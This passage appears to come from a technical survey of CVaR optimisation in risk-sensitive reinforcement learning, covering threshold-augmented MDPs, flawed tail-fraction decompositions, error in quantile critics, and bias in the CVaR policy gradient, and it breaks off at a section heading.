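1. Fix a threshold y, and look for the policy with the smallest expected shortfall E[(y − G)⁺].
2. Add to the state the part of the threshold that remains. After a reward r, the new threshold is (y − r)/γ, where the division expresses it in the units of the next step. The agent chooses its action from the original state and this number.
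3. Solve the resulting risk-neutral problem for every y, and pick the y with the highest value of the formula.

Bäuerle and Ott prove that no other information from the history is needed. The table shows the method applied to the gamble example at α = 0.5 without discounting. The middle columns give the expected shortfall after the agent has lost 10.

| Initial y | Threshold after the loss | Shortfall, sure 0 | Shortfall, gamble | Value of the formula |
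|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −10 |
| −6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −10 |
| −4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | −9 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 | −9 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 11 | −11 |

The maximum is −9, and the agent reaches it by gambling. The search over y has to be thorough, because the value is flat from −10 to −6 before it rises. Lim and Malik describe a version that alternates between finding the best policy for the current y and setting y to that policy's VaR. If it starts at y = −10, it selects the sure option, whose VaR is also −10, so it stops at the inferior policy.

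The remaining threshold also determines how past luck should affect caution. Lim and Malik write that an agent can take more risk after collecting large rewards, while Moghimi and Ku write that it becomes more careful after good fortune. Either can happen. An agent offered the +6 or −4 gamble should accept it if the remaining threshold is above 4, because most or all of the possible outcomes then count towards the shortfall. It should refuse if the threshold is between −4 and 4. If the threshold is below −4, the choice makes no difference, because even losing 4 leaves no shortfall.

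The main drawback of the method is that the agent receives its only reward, −(y − G)⁺, at the end of the episode, so it has to work out which of perhaps hundreds of actions caused a shortfall. *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) points out that when y is near the VaR, this reward is also zero in roughly 1 − α of episodes, or about 19 in 20 at α = 0.05.

The other drawback is that the agent needs an extra continuous input, the threshold y. Lim and Malik worry that the agent may need to experience each transition many times under different thresholds. This is less serious for methods that learn from stored data, because the environment's response does not depend on y, so the agent can relabel one stored transition with many thresholds.

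Lim and Malik's own method stores one return distribution for each state and action, rather than one for each threshold y as well. The agent picks its first action by CVaR, sets y to the VaR of that action's distribution, and from then on chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall. In the second mishap problem, y starts at 1. After the mishap, the risky action has an expected shortfall of 0.3 and the sure one 0.95, so the agent correctly takes the risky action. Lim and Malik prove that the correct distribution is a fixed point of their update if there is a unique optimal policy, that policy depends only on the current state, and a further condition holds. Whether learning converges to that distribution from other starting points is an open question.

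### Splitting the tail fraction across successor states

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, took a different route, which tracks a tail fraction instead of a threshold. A tail fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to put on a grid than a sum of rewards with no natural limits. The method builds on the adversary who can multiply probabilities by up to 1/α. For a fixed policy, and leaving out the immediate reward,

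CVaR_α(G) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(G | s′)

where s′ is the next state, each ξ(s′) lies between 0 and 1/α, and the weights P(s′)ξ(s′) sum to 1. If the adversary doubles the probability of a successor state, the tail fraction doubles there too. In the gamble example, the adversary doubles the probability of the losing branch. The tail fraction in that branch becomes 1, so the agent maximises the mean and takes the gamble.

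To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues let the agent choose the best action separately at each successor state and tail fraction, inside the minimum. Several later papers adopted this method, and researchers applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that the method can fail no matter how fine the grid of tail fractions is.

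Their counterexample has α = 0.5 and two equally likely starting states. In the first, a risky action returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, and a safe action returns 0. The second state always returns 10. The table shows each policy's value under three of the weights the adversary can put on the first state.

| Weight on the first state | Risky policy | Safe policy | Better of the two |
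|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The CVaR of a policy is the lowest value in its column, which is −14 for the risky policy and 0 for the safe one, so the best achievable CVaR is 0. The decomposition instead takes the lowest value in the last column, which is 4, and no policy achieves this. In effect, the method lets the agent see the adversary's weights before it chooses an action, whereas the CVaR of a real policy is determined by the weights that are worst for that policy. A finer grid cannot correct this, because the error is in the order of the maximum and the minimum.

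The error can also make the method choose a bad action. In a second example at α = 0.5, the best action has a CVaR of 50, but the method selects an action with a CVaR of 0 and reports it as 100. Hau and colleagues show that the loss can be arbitrarily large. The formula remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy that ignores the tail fraction, and their result does not affect methods that track accumulated reward.

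Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the problem to evaluation. When the policy depends on the running tail fraction, the calculated value is an upper bound on the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also constructed a task in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every initial α. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

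### Two repairs from 2026

Both repairs keep the threshold from Bäuerle and Ott and give the agent information before the end of the episode.

*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) first identifies a further problem with the original method in tasks that have no fixed end. The method's update contains no reward, so each new value is γ times an average of old values. Repeating the update shrinks any bounded initial estimate towards zero, and the agent cannot tell which action is better if every value is zero. The true value function is unbounded, because the shortfall grows without limit as y rises. The original update reaches it only if the initial estimate belongs to a restricted class of unbounded functions, which is hard to enforce with a neural network.

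Their solution is to pay the agent at every step for the change in its positive remaining threshold:

new reward = (y)⁺ − (y − r)⁺

Because the next threshold is (y − r)/γ, the discounted rewards telescope to (y₀)⁺ − (y₀ − G)⁺, where y₀ is the initial threshold. This differs from the old final reward only by (y₀)⁺, which no action can change, so the best policy for each y₀ stays the same. In the gamble example with y₀ = 0, the agent receives a reward of −10 as soon as it loses 10, then 6 or −4 from the gamble.

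With this reward, the value function is bounded, and each update shrinks the distance between any two bounded estimates to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to the correct value function from any bounded initial estimate. Muni and colleagues also show that the agent can restrict y to a finite interval without losing optimality, and they bound the error from discretising y. One training run covers every α, because changing α changes only the best initial y. This avoids the limitation that Godbout and Durand found in policies that track a tail fraction.

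The redistribution helps less when all rewards are zero or negative, the case Muni and colleagues analyse on a grid. The best y₀ is then at most zero, and the new reward stays at zero until the accumulated return falls below y₀. If y₀ is −50 and each collision costs 1, the first fifty collisions produce a reward of 0 (ignoring discounting) and each later one produces −1. The agent learns sooner what went wrong in a bad episode, but it still receives only zeros in an episode whose return stays above y₀.

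Kim and Min instead split the expected shortfall into two predictions. For a remaining threshold y, g predicts the probability that the future return is at most y, and f predicts the average future return with every return above y counted as zero. The agent chooses the action that maximises f − g·y, which is the negative expected shortfall. After the loss in the gamble example, the remaining threshold is 10 and both actions have g = 1. The gamble has f = 1 and scores −9, while the sure option has f = 0 and scores −10.

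The function f can be learned step by step:

f(s, y, a) = E[ f(s′, y − r, a′) + r · g(s′, y − r, a′) ]

Each reward thus counts in proportion to the probability that the episode will end in the tail. Good episodes also provide information, because they lower the predicted tail probability. Kim and Min argue that this probability is easier to learn than the size of tail losses when tail episodes are few and vary widely. They prove that choosing the action with the best f − g·y at every state and threshold never reduces the best CVaR available over y.

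The theorems assume that the number of steps is fixed and that no single value of the remaining return has positive probability. Many tasks with fixed rewards violate the second assumption, as does the gamble example, although the formulas still give the correct answer of −9 in that example. The theorems also assume that f and g are exact, whereas a deep agent learns both by bootstrapping, and an error in g carries over into f.

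### The cost of ignoring accumulated reward

Many CVaR methods search only among policies that depend on the current state alone. Luo and Delage acknowledge that the optimal policy generally depends on the history, but note that these simpler policies have worked well in earlier experiments.

The loss is zero if the state already reveals what matters about the past, as it does in the original gamble example. To create a loss, suppose that the first step gives 0 or −10 with equal probability and that both outcomes lead to the same state, where the agent chooses between the sure 0 and the gamble. At α = 0.75, the results are:

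| Policy | Static CVaR |
|---|---|
| Always take the sure 0 | −6.67 |
| Always gamble | −7.33 |
| Gamble only after losing 10 | −6.00 |

The loss from ignoring accumulated reward is 0.67 here, and randomising between the two actions does not reduce it. At α = 0.5 the loss is zero, because always gambling achieves the optimal −9. Multiplying every reward by 100 also multiplies the loss by 100, so no constant can bound it across tasks. A useful bound would have to depend on the range of returns and on how much information the state contains about the past, and there does not seem to be a general one.

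Good benchmark results do not establish which CVaR an agent is optimising, because they usually compare restricted policies with each other, and the best history-dependent policy is unknown. A direct test would train the same agent with and without the remaining threshold as an input. This adds only one number to the input, but the agent must also choose actions that minimise the expected shortfall below that threshold. If it still maximises the critic's CVaR at each state, it will refuse the gamble even with the extra input.

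## Analysis of quantile critics: how the tail is learned and where error enters

A quantile critic predicts quantiles of the return or cost distribution, and an agent estimates CVaR by averaging the predictions in the tail. For costs, the tail quantiles are at levels close to 1, where the critic has the least data.

### Quantile regression

A critic that predicts the mean usually minimises squared error. To predict the quantile at level τ, it minimises a lopsided loss instead. For a prediction v and an observed cost z, the loss is

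τ(z − v) if z ≥ v, and (1 − τ)(v − z) if z < v

At τ = 0.95, the quantile loss weights a prediction that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The average loss is smallest when 95% of outcomes lie below the prediction, because predictions are then too high 19 times as often as they are too low, which offsets the weighting.

If a crash costs 50 and happens in 2% of episodes, the average loss for a prediction v between 0 and 50 is 0.95 + 0.03v at τ = 0.95 and 0.99 − 0.01v at τ = 0.99. The best prediction is therefore 0 at level 0.95 and 50 at level 0.99. Both are the correct quantiles, because the crashes occupy the levels above 0.98.

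A critic that learns from one sample at a time raises v by τ times the step size when the outcome is above v and lowers it by 1 − τ times the step size when the outcome is below v, regardless of how far the outcome is from v.

### Bootstrapped targets at fixed levels

The critic could learn from the total costs of finished episodes, but deep agents usually bootstrap. The cost return C(s, a) from a state and action has the same distribution as

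c + γ C(s′, a′)

where c is the immediate cost and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. This is the distributional Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation says only that the two sides have the same mean.

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier agent, QR-DQN, that applies quantile regression to these targets. QR-DQN predicts m quantiles at the fixed levels (2i − 1)/(2m), for i from 1 to m. With m = 4, the levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the immediate cost is 1, γ is 0.9 and the predicted quantiles at the next state are 0, 0, 10 and 50, then the targets are 1, 1, 10 and 46. The critic treats these targets as four equally likely outcomes and subtracts each of its four current predictions from each target, which gives 16 temporal-difference errors.

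### Implicit quantile networks

An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the level as an input, so it can predict a quantile at any level. Dabney and colleagues train it on a stored transition as follows:

1. Draw N levels τ_i for the current state and N′ levels τ′_j for the next state, all uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Turn each level into 64 numbers, cos(πkτ) for k from 0 to 63. A trained layer converts these into a vector of the same length as the network's features for the state. The network multiplies the two vectors element by element, and its final layers output the predicted quantile for each action.
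3. Compute the N × N′ pairwise errors δ_ij = c + γ Z(s′, a′; τ′_j) − Z(s, a; τ_i), where Z is the network's prediction.
4. Weight each error by τ_i if it is positive and by 1 − τ_i if it is negative, as in quantile regression. The loss uses a smoothed version of the error's absolute value (the Huber loss), which is quadratic for errors up to a threshold κ and linear beyond it.

To calculate CVaR, one samples quantile levels only from the tail and averages the critic's predictions at those levels. The levels run from 0 to α for a return and from 1 − α to 1 for a cost return.

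In 2018, Dabney and colleagues tested an agent that chose its actions by CVaR at α = 0.1 on six Atari games. It did better than the ordinary IQN agent on Asterix and Assault, and somewhat worse on Q*bert and Space Invaders. They suggest that caution may have helped because agents that survive longer often score more points. They evaluated the agents by mean return, so the test does not show whether CVaR improved the worst episodes. The agent chose its actions greedily, so it was not guaranteed to optimise static CVaR.

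### How quantile error becomes CVaR error

Let e(u) be the critic's error at level u, meaning its predicted quantile minus the true one. For a cost return,

estimated CVaR − true CVaR = (1/α) ∫ e(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Errors outside the tail have no effect, and errors of opposite sign within it cancel. In the worst case they all have the same sign. The CVaR error is then the average absolute error in the tail, which gives two bounds:

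- **Average error.** The integral of |e(u)| over the tail is at most its integral over all levels. That larger integral is the Wasserstein-1 distance W1 between the two distributions, so the CVaR error is at most W1/α.
- **Root-mean-square error.** Let δ be the root-mean-square error over all levels. The tail contains a share α of the levels, so the mean squared error within it is at most δ²/α. An average absolute error never exceeds the root-mean-square error, so the CVaR error is at most δ/√α.

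Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove the second bound, and an intermediate step of their proof yields the first. Which one is tighter depends on where the errors lie. At α = 0.05:

| Error | Actual CVaR error | W1/α | δ/√α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at every level | 1 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 1 at every level in the worst 5%, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 in the worst 0.5%, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 3.2 |

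A critic can therefore have a small average error and still estimate CVaR badly. If the average error is 1 on a cost scale of 100, the CVaR at α = 0.05 could be off by 20, because all of the error could fall in the worst 5% of outcomes.

Keswani and colleagues note that an agent could allow for this error by lowering its cost limit by δ/√α. With a limit of 25 and δ = 5, the new limit would be 17.9 at α = 0.5, the level they use, but only 2.6 at α = 0.05. They keep the original limit because calculating δ requires the true distribution. They argue that δ is small in practice because the critic's training loss quickly falls to a low value. This is weak evidence because the targets are bootstrapped, so the loss can be low even when the predictions and targets are both wrong.

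### A catastrophe between the levels

*Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) divides the error in a quantile critic's mean prediction into three parts. The first comes from an imperfect fit to the targets, the second from using stored transitions in place of the true transition probabilities, and the third from using a limited number of quantiles. More quantiles can remove only the third part, but it can be very large for CVaR.

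Suppose an episode has a cost of 1,000 with probability 0.005 and 0 otherwise. The true CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.005 × 1,000/0.05 = 100. A critic with 51 fixed levels has its highest level at 101/102, or about 0.990, but the cost is 1,000 only at levels above 0.995. All 51 quantiles are exactly right, but they are all 0, so the estimated CVaR is 0. The W1 distance between the true and estimated distributions is 5, so the bound W1/α is 100, which equals the error.

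Adding levels does not reduce this error smoothly. The estimated CVaR is still 0 with 100 levels but jumps to 198 with 101, because the highest level then falls just inside the catastrophic tail and is assigned a probability of 1/101, almost twice the true 0.005.

The error is much smaller for a smooth tail. If costs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, 51 exact quantiles give a CVaR of 3.85 at α = 0.05, against a true value of 4.00. The estimate is too low because each quantile is taken at the midpoint of its slice of probability, and costs rise faster and faster along the tail, so the cost at the midpoint is below the slice's average.

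An IQN has no fixed quantile levels, and Dabney and colleagues write that its accuracy depends instead on the size of the network and the amount of training. But its output is a continuous function of the level, so it can only approximate a sudden jump from 0 to 1,000. The fastest of its 64 cosines takes about 1.6% of the range of levels to go from peak to trough. The network can still produce a steeper rise within the last 0.5%, but it has to learn large weights.

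### Few samples from the far tail

IQN training also rarely samples the highest quantile levels. Dabney and colleagues tried 1, 8, 32 and 64 levels for the current and next states, and found that 8 for each gave most of the long-term benefit. With 8 levels drawn uniformly, only about 4% of updates on a given transition (1 − 0.995⁸) include a level in the top 0.5%.

If the catastrophe lies further ahead and is equally rare from the next state, the levels drawn for the next state must also include one in the top 0.5%. The draws for both states include such a level in about one update in 650. Dabney and colleagues judged the number of levels by average game score, which does not measure accuracy in the tail.

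One remedy is to draw the current state's levels τ more often from the tail. This does not change the correct quantile at any level, because each level has its own loss. The next state's levels τ′ must still be drawn uniformly, or the targets would contain too many bad outcomes.

Sampling also adds noise when the agent calculates CVaR. Suppose an IQN has learned the catastrophe example perfectly, and the agent averages the quantile values at 32 random levels from the worst 5%. The estimate is 100 on average, with a standard error of 53, and is 0 about 3% of the time. In training this noise averages out over many updates, but it can change which action looks safest in a single decision. Using 32 evenly spaced levels instead gives 94 every time.

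### Huber smoothing

With the smoothed loss, the best prediction is no longer exactly a quantile. Suppose a crash costs 1 and has probability 0.02, and κ = 1. Every possible error then falls in the quadratic part of the loss, and the best prediction at level τ is

0.02τ / (0.02τ + 0.98(1 − τ))

| Level | True quantile | Prediction with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.975 | 0 | 0.44 |
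| 0.99 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.95 |

Smoothing turns the jump at 0.98 into a gradual rise. In this example it raises the CVaR at α = 0.05 from 0.40 to 0.50, and the mean of the predicted distribution from 0.02 to 0.06.

The bias cannot exceed κ in a single regression. If v were more than κ above the true quantile, at least a share τ of the outcomes would pull it down at full strength with weight 1 − τ, and at most a share 1 − τ would pull it up with weight τ. The downward pull would be at least as strong as the upward pull, so lowering v would not increase the loss. The same argument applies when v is below the quantile. Since no quantile moves by more than κ, neither does CVaR.

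Under bootstrapping, each step can add as much as κ to the error already in the next state's predictions, so the worst-case total is κ/(1 − γ), or 100κ at γ = 0.99. Smoothing with κ = 1 hardly matters for a single cost of 1,000, but it could matter a great deal in Keswani and colleagues' driving test, where each collision costs 1 and the limit on the cost return is 0.1. Designers can avoid most of the problem by making κ small compared with the costs.

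### Crossing quantiles

True quantiles never fall as the level rises, but neither QR-DQN nor IQN enforces this, so a critic may predict a higher cost at level 0.96 than at 0.97, an error called quantile crossing. Kuang and colleagues trained a quantile critic on a chain of six states that ends in a reward with several peaks. After 10,000 steps, the predictions fitted well near the peaks but poorly between them and in the tails, where crossing was also worst. They attribute this to the small number of samples there.

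When quantiles cross, the CVaR estimate depends on whether the predictions are sorted before averaging. Suppose a critic has 100 levels, and its top five predict costs of 40, 55, 50, 70 and 60, while the next level down predicts 65. Averaging the top five levels gives a CVaR of 55, while sorting all the predictions first and averaging the five largest gives 60.

Sorting the predicted quantiles never increases their average absolute error over all levels, because the true quantiles are in order too. It also never lowers the estimated CVaR of a cost, so any change it makes is conservative. But if the errors are noise with mean zero, averaging the unsorted predictions at the tail levels gives an unbiased estimate, while sorting first makes the estimate too high on average.

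Some networks are built so that their quantiles cannot cross. Kuang and colleagues write that these designs may still systematically overestimate or underestimate the quantiles, and that a version based on splines takes a lot of computation to run.

Their own method reduces the noise's effect on the mean without removing the noise itself. It fits a curve to all the quantiles, using the distribution's mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis, and gives less weight to levels below 0.1 and above 0.9. This is sensible for estimating a mean, but for CVaR at α = 0.05 it would have the same weakness as a Pareto fit, because the tail estimate would come mostly from the rest of the distribution.

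### Bootstrapping repeats the rounding

A critic with fixed levels rounds the distribution every time it bootstraps, and the rounding errors can build up. For example, suppose an episode lasts up to 100 steps, and each step has a 0.005 probability of a crash that costs 1,000 and ends the episode. The chance of a crash during the episode is 39%, so the true CVaR at α = 0.05 is 1,000.

With 51 levels, the critic's quantiles at the last step are all 0 because the crash probability is too small to reach the highest level. At the step before, the target distribution again has a 0.005 probability of a crash, followed by a next state whose quantiles are all 0, so the critic's quantiles are all 0 there too. The same happens at every earlier step, so the estimated CVaR at the first step is 0.

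The number of levels alone does not explain this failure. If the same critic learned from the total costs of whole episodes, 20 of its 51 quantiles would be 1,000, and the CVaR would be correct. More levels help, but not evenly. With 200 levels, bootstrapping gives the correct CVaR but puts the chance of a crash at 50% instead of 39%.

Bootstrapping can also assign probability to a return that never occurs. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2024) studies the tabular form of the method, which stores separate quantiles for each state. In one example, an agent moves between a state with a reward of 2 and a state with a reward of −1, with γ = 0.9. With two quantiles per state, the learned distribution at the first state puts half of its probability on a return of 20. That return would require a reward of 2 at every step forever, which has probability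 zero. This happens because the upper quantile bootstraps from itself and the other quantiles bootstrap from it. With 100 quantiles, one is still at 20, but the learned distribution as a whole is very close to the true one.

They also prove a limit on the total error. If V_max and V_min are the largest and smallest possible discounted returns, the distribution that the method converges to satisfies

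W1 ≤ (V_max − V_min) / (2m(1 − γ))

Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023) explain the two parts of a similar bound for the mean in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*. Replacing a distribution with m midpoints once gives an error proportional to the range divided by m. The bound has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) because the critic discards information again at every bootstrapping step.

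For costs between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the possible cost returns run from 0 to 100, and the bound on W1 with m quantile levels is 5,000/m. With 51 levels, the bound is 98, almost the whole range. Dividing by α = 0.05 gives a CVaR bound of 100,000/m, so guaranteeing an error of at most 1 would take 100,000 levels.

This worst-case bound shrinks when there is less randomness to round. If everything becomes deterministic after k steps, Rowland and colleagues multiply the bound by 1 − γᵏ. With k = 5, that reduces the 98 to about 5.

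These results do not apply directly to an IQN because it does not round to fixed levels. But if its fit smooths away the top 1% of the distribution at every step, the crash can disappear from its estimates in the same way.

### How long training takes

The 2024 paper by Rowland and colleagues proves that, for a fixed policy, tabular quantile learning converges with probability 1 to the fixed points of its update. Unlike the usual proofs for mean predictions, this one does not require rewards to have finite variance, because one extreme outcome cannot move a quantile by more than one step size. The 2023 paper found that, on small tasks with heavy-tailed rewards, averaging 128 learned quantiles estimated the mean return more accurately after 1,000 updates than learning the mean directly.

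The same property makes learning slow when a cost is rare and very large. The catastrophe costs 1,000 with probability 0.005, so the prediction at level 0.9975 should be 1,000. If the prediction starts at 0, it rises by 0.9975 times the step size in 0.5% of updates and falls by 0.0025 times the step size in the rest, for an average net rise of 0.0025 times the step size per update. With a step size of 0.01, it takes about 40 million updates to reach 1,000. Rowland and colleagues used that step size in a small chain example with modest rewards, where five quantiles settled after about 6,000 updates.

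A larger step speeds this up but leaves more noise at the end. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, work out the trade-off. With a constant step size η, the error falls quickly at first and then stays at a level of order √η. With a step size that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, tuned to the task, the error of the worst quantile at the worst state after T steps is of order

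√(m/T)

ignoring logarithmic factors. An extreme quantile feels only a weak pull towards its correct value, because few outcomes lie near it. But its updates also vary less, and this partly makes up for the weak pull. The proof keeps the two effects together, which gives a better rate than assuming the largest possible noise at every level.

Doubling the number of levels, m, halves the bound on the rounding error, but the formula implies that halving the training error at the same time takes eight times as many steps.

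The result is narrow because Cheng and colleagues assume a table of states, a fixed policy, and a fresh sampled transition for every state at every step. They also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have a smooth probability density, which rules out fixed penalties, such as 1 for a collision, and therefore every crash example above. The best step size depends on properties of the task that a designer would not usually know. The √(m/T) error is the distance to the fixed point, not to the true distribution. In the 100-step crash example, a critic with 51 levels could reach its fixed point exactly and still give a CVaR of 0.

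### The critic's uncertainty and the environment's randomness

Dabney and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Intrinsic uncertainty is the randomness of the returns, which remains however much data the agent collects. Parametric uncertainty is uncertainty about the critic's estimates, and more data reduces it. A quantile critic aims to learn only the intrinsic uncertainty, but errors in its estimates can make its CVaR too low or too high.

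A quantile critic can underestimate tail risk when data are scarce, as with small batches of episodes. If an action is tried ten times without a crash, a critic fitted to those attempts estimates a crash probability of zero, even though an action with a 20% crash probability would produce ten safe attempts in a row 11% of the time.

The estimated CVaR can be too high because bootstrapping turns the critic's errors into apparent risk. Suppose an action leads at random to one of many equivalent states, each with a future cost of exactly 10. The critic's predictions for these states have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A critic that predicts only the mean would average these errors out and estimate 10, but a quantile critic treats the differences between its predictions as real randomness in the cost. Ignoring discounting, it estimates a CVaR of 14.1 at α = 0.05,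 when the true CVaR is 10.

Training several critics can help to separate the two, because disagreement between their predictions is a sign of parametric uncertainty. Keswani and colleagues train several critics for reward but only one for cost. They add noise when training the reward critics to keep them different from each other, but the same noise made the cost critic's training less stable. Their CVaR estimate therefore doesn't account separately for uncertainty about the cost critic.

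### Which results carry over to neural networks

The bounds W1/α and δ/√α hold for any critic, including a neural network, because they compare two sets of quantiles and do not depend on how the critic learned them. The resolution limit applies to any network with fixed output levels, and the sampling probabilities apply to any IQN that draws its levels uniformly.

The convergence theorem, the fixed-point bound and the √(m/T) rate do not carry over to network critics. They rely on two facts about the largest quantile error at any state: applying the distributional Bellman equation shrinks it to at most γ times its previous size, and reading off the quantiles of the result does not increase it. A network replaces the second step with a fit that is good on average over the stored data. Updating a table entry changes only one state's predictions, but fitting a network can improve common states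 while making a rare one worse, so the largest error can grow.

The theorems also assume a fixed policy, but a learning agent's policy changes. Rowland and colleagues leave neural networks and changing policies to future work. Dabney and colleagues listed convergence for risk-sensitive policies as an open question in 2018.

A network can also be more accurate than a table, because after learning from crashes in one part of the environment, it may predict them in similar states where none has occurred yet. The theory does not establish whether this benefit outweighs the extra errors, so a particular critic's accuracy has to be measured by running its policy many times from the same state and comparing the costs with the predicted quantiles.

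## Analysis of the CVaR policy gradient and why it stalls

An agent can also maximise CVaR without a critic, by updating its policy from the worst episodes in each batch. This method, the CVaR policy gradient, targets static CVaR, so it avoids the critic's errors and the mistakes of greedy action selection. But it learns slowly, and on some tasks it stops learning.

### Deriving the update

Suppose the return G has a density f(x) that depends on the policy's weights θ, and let q be its VaR at tail fraction α. With both integrals running up to q, the definitions are

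∫ f(x) dx = α and CVaR = (1/α) ∫ x f(x) dx

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, differentiated both with respect to θ. Because q moves when θ does, each derivative has an extra term at the boundary:

0 = ∫ ∇f dx + f(q)∇q

∇CVaR = (1/α) [ ∫ x ∇f dx + q f(q)∇q ]

The first line gives f(q)∇q = −∫ ∇f dx. Substituting this into the second removes the unknown ∇q:

∇CVaR = (1/α) ∫ (x − q) ∇f dx = E[ (G − q) ∇log f(G) | G ≤ q ]

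The agent does not know the density of its returns, but it does know its own action probabilities. An episode's probability is a product of these and the environment's transition probabilities, which do not depend on θ. Tamar and colleagues prove that the agent can therefore replace ∇log f with the episode's score, S = Σ ∇log π(a_t | s_t). The score is the direction in which to move the weights to make that episode's actions more likely. The update has four steps:

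1. Run N episodes with the current policy and sort them by return.
2. Take the αN-th lowest return as the estimated quantile q̂.
3. Multiply the score of each of the αN worst episodes by its return minus q̂, add up the results and divide by αN.
4. Move θ a small distance in the resulting direction.

Suppose N = 100, α = 0.05 and the five lowest returns are −40, −12, −10, −8 and −5. Then q̂ is −5 and the weights are −35, −7, −5, −3 and 0. No weight can be positive, so the update only discourages actions. The other 95 episodes contribute nothing, and good actions become more likely only because action probabilities must sum to 1.

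The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula gives the same update with less work. With y fixed, the policy gradient of its end-of-episode reward, −(y − G)⁺/α, weights each episode whose return G is below y by G − y. At the maximum over y, a small change in y has no first-order effect on the objective, so the agent can set y to q̂ and treat it as a constant.

### Why the quantile is not a free baseline

An ordinary policy gradient weights each score by G − b, where the baseline b can be any constant. The choice of b affects only the noise, because scores average to zero over all episodes: making some episodes more likely makes others less likely. Over the worst α of episodes, the average is instead

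E[S | G ≤ q] = (1/α) ∇P(G ≤ q), with q held fixed

Replacing q with another baseline b adds (q − b) · E[S | G ≤ q] to the gradient. The expectation is nonzero whenever a change in θ alters how often returns fall below the current threshold q.

The error can reverse the update. Adding 100 to every return in the example should not change what the agent learns, and it doesn't when the quantile is the baseline. With no baseline, the five weights become 60, 88, 90, 92 and 95, all positive, so the update encourages the actions in the five worst episodes.

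Tamar and colleagues give an example with a normally distributed return that has mean θ and standard deviation 1. Raising θ by 1 raises the CVaR by 1, so the true gradient is 1. At α = 0.5, omitting the quantile changes this to 1 − 0.80θ, which is negative once θ exceeds 1.25. (The paper has the sign of the extra term wrong and places the reversal at θ below −1.25.)

Many policy gradient implementations normalise the weights by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The division only changes the step size, but the subtraction changes the objective. If the code normalises within the five worst episodes, it subtracts their mean of −15, and the weights before division are −25, 3, 5, 7 and 10. The update then makes four of the five worst episodes more likely. If the code instead subtracts the mean of the whole batch, say 20, the weights run from −60 to −25. This adds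 the same penalty to every episode below the threshold, which pushes the policy to make such episodes rarer but gives their severity less influence than it should have.

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference by what the policy controls. When the tail consists of episodes, a policy update changes their total probability, so episodes at the boundary must enter or leave the tail to keep its share at α. The paper studies agents that face many tasks and defines the tail as the worst fraction α of tasks, ranked by mean return. The policy cannot change how often each task occurs, so any constant baseline adds no bias to the gradient estimate in this setting.

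They also write that CVaR methods for a single task must either do without a critic as the baseline or accept a biased gradient. That applies when the baseline is subtracted only from the tail episodes. In the Rockafellar-Uryasev version, all N episodes have a reward, which is zero for those above y, and subtracting a baseline from all of them adds no bias. In the example, the 100 weights average −0.5. Subtracting this average gives the 95 better episodes a weight of 0.5 each, so they contribute to the update.

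### Estimating the quantile from the same batch

The gradient formula contains the true quantile, but the agent estimates it as q̂ from the same episodes it then weights. Tamar and colleagues prove that the resulting bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. They split the bias into two parts. The part from putting the wrong episodes in the tail shrinks faster than 1/√N, and the part from subtracting the wrong baseline is bounded by the average error in q̂.

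The bias can be much smaller than this bound. If θ shifts the whole return distribution without changing its shape, as in the normal example, the true gradient is 1 and the estimate averages exactly (αN − 1)/(αN). The estimate is too small because the episode at the quantile always has zero weight. At α = 0.05, the average is 0.8 with 100 episodes and 0.98 with 1,000. With 20 episodes, the estimate is always zero because the only episode in the tail is the one at the quantile. Here the bias shortens the step without changing its direction, but in other problems it could also change the direction.

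Tamar and colleagues also prove that repeated updates converge to a local optimum of CVaR, under these conditions:

- The return is bounded and continuously distributed, with a positive density at the quantile.
- The quantile has bounded derivatives with respect to θ, and CVaR has continuous ones.
- The log-probabilities of actions have bounded derivatives.
- The step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
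- The bias at each step, multiplied by the step size, also has a finite sum.

The last condition requires the batch to grow without limit. With step size 1/i at update i, a batch of (log i)⁴ episodes is enough, which is about 2,300 at update 1,000 and 36,000 at update one million. Deep agents generally keep the batch size fixed, so the theorem does not cover them.

### The loss of a factor of 1/α

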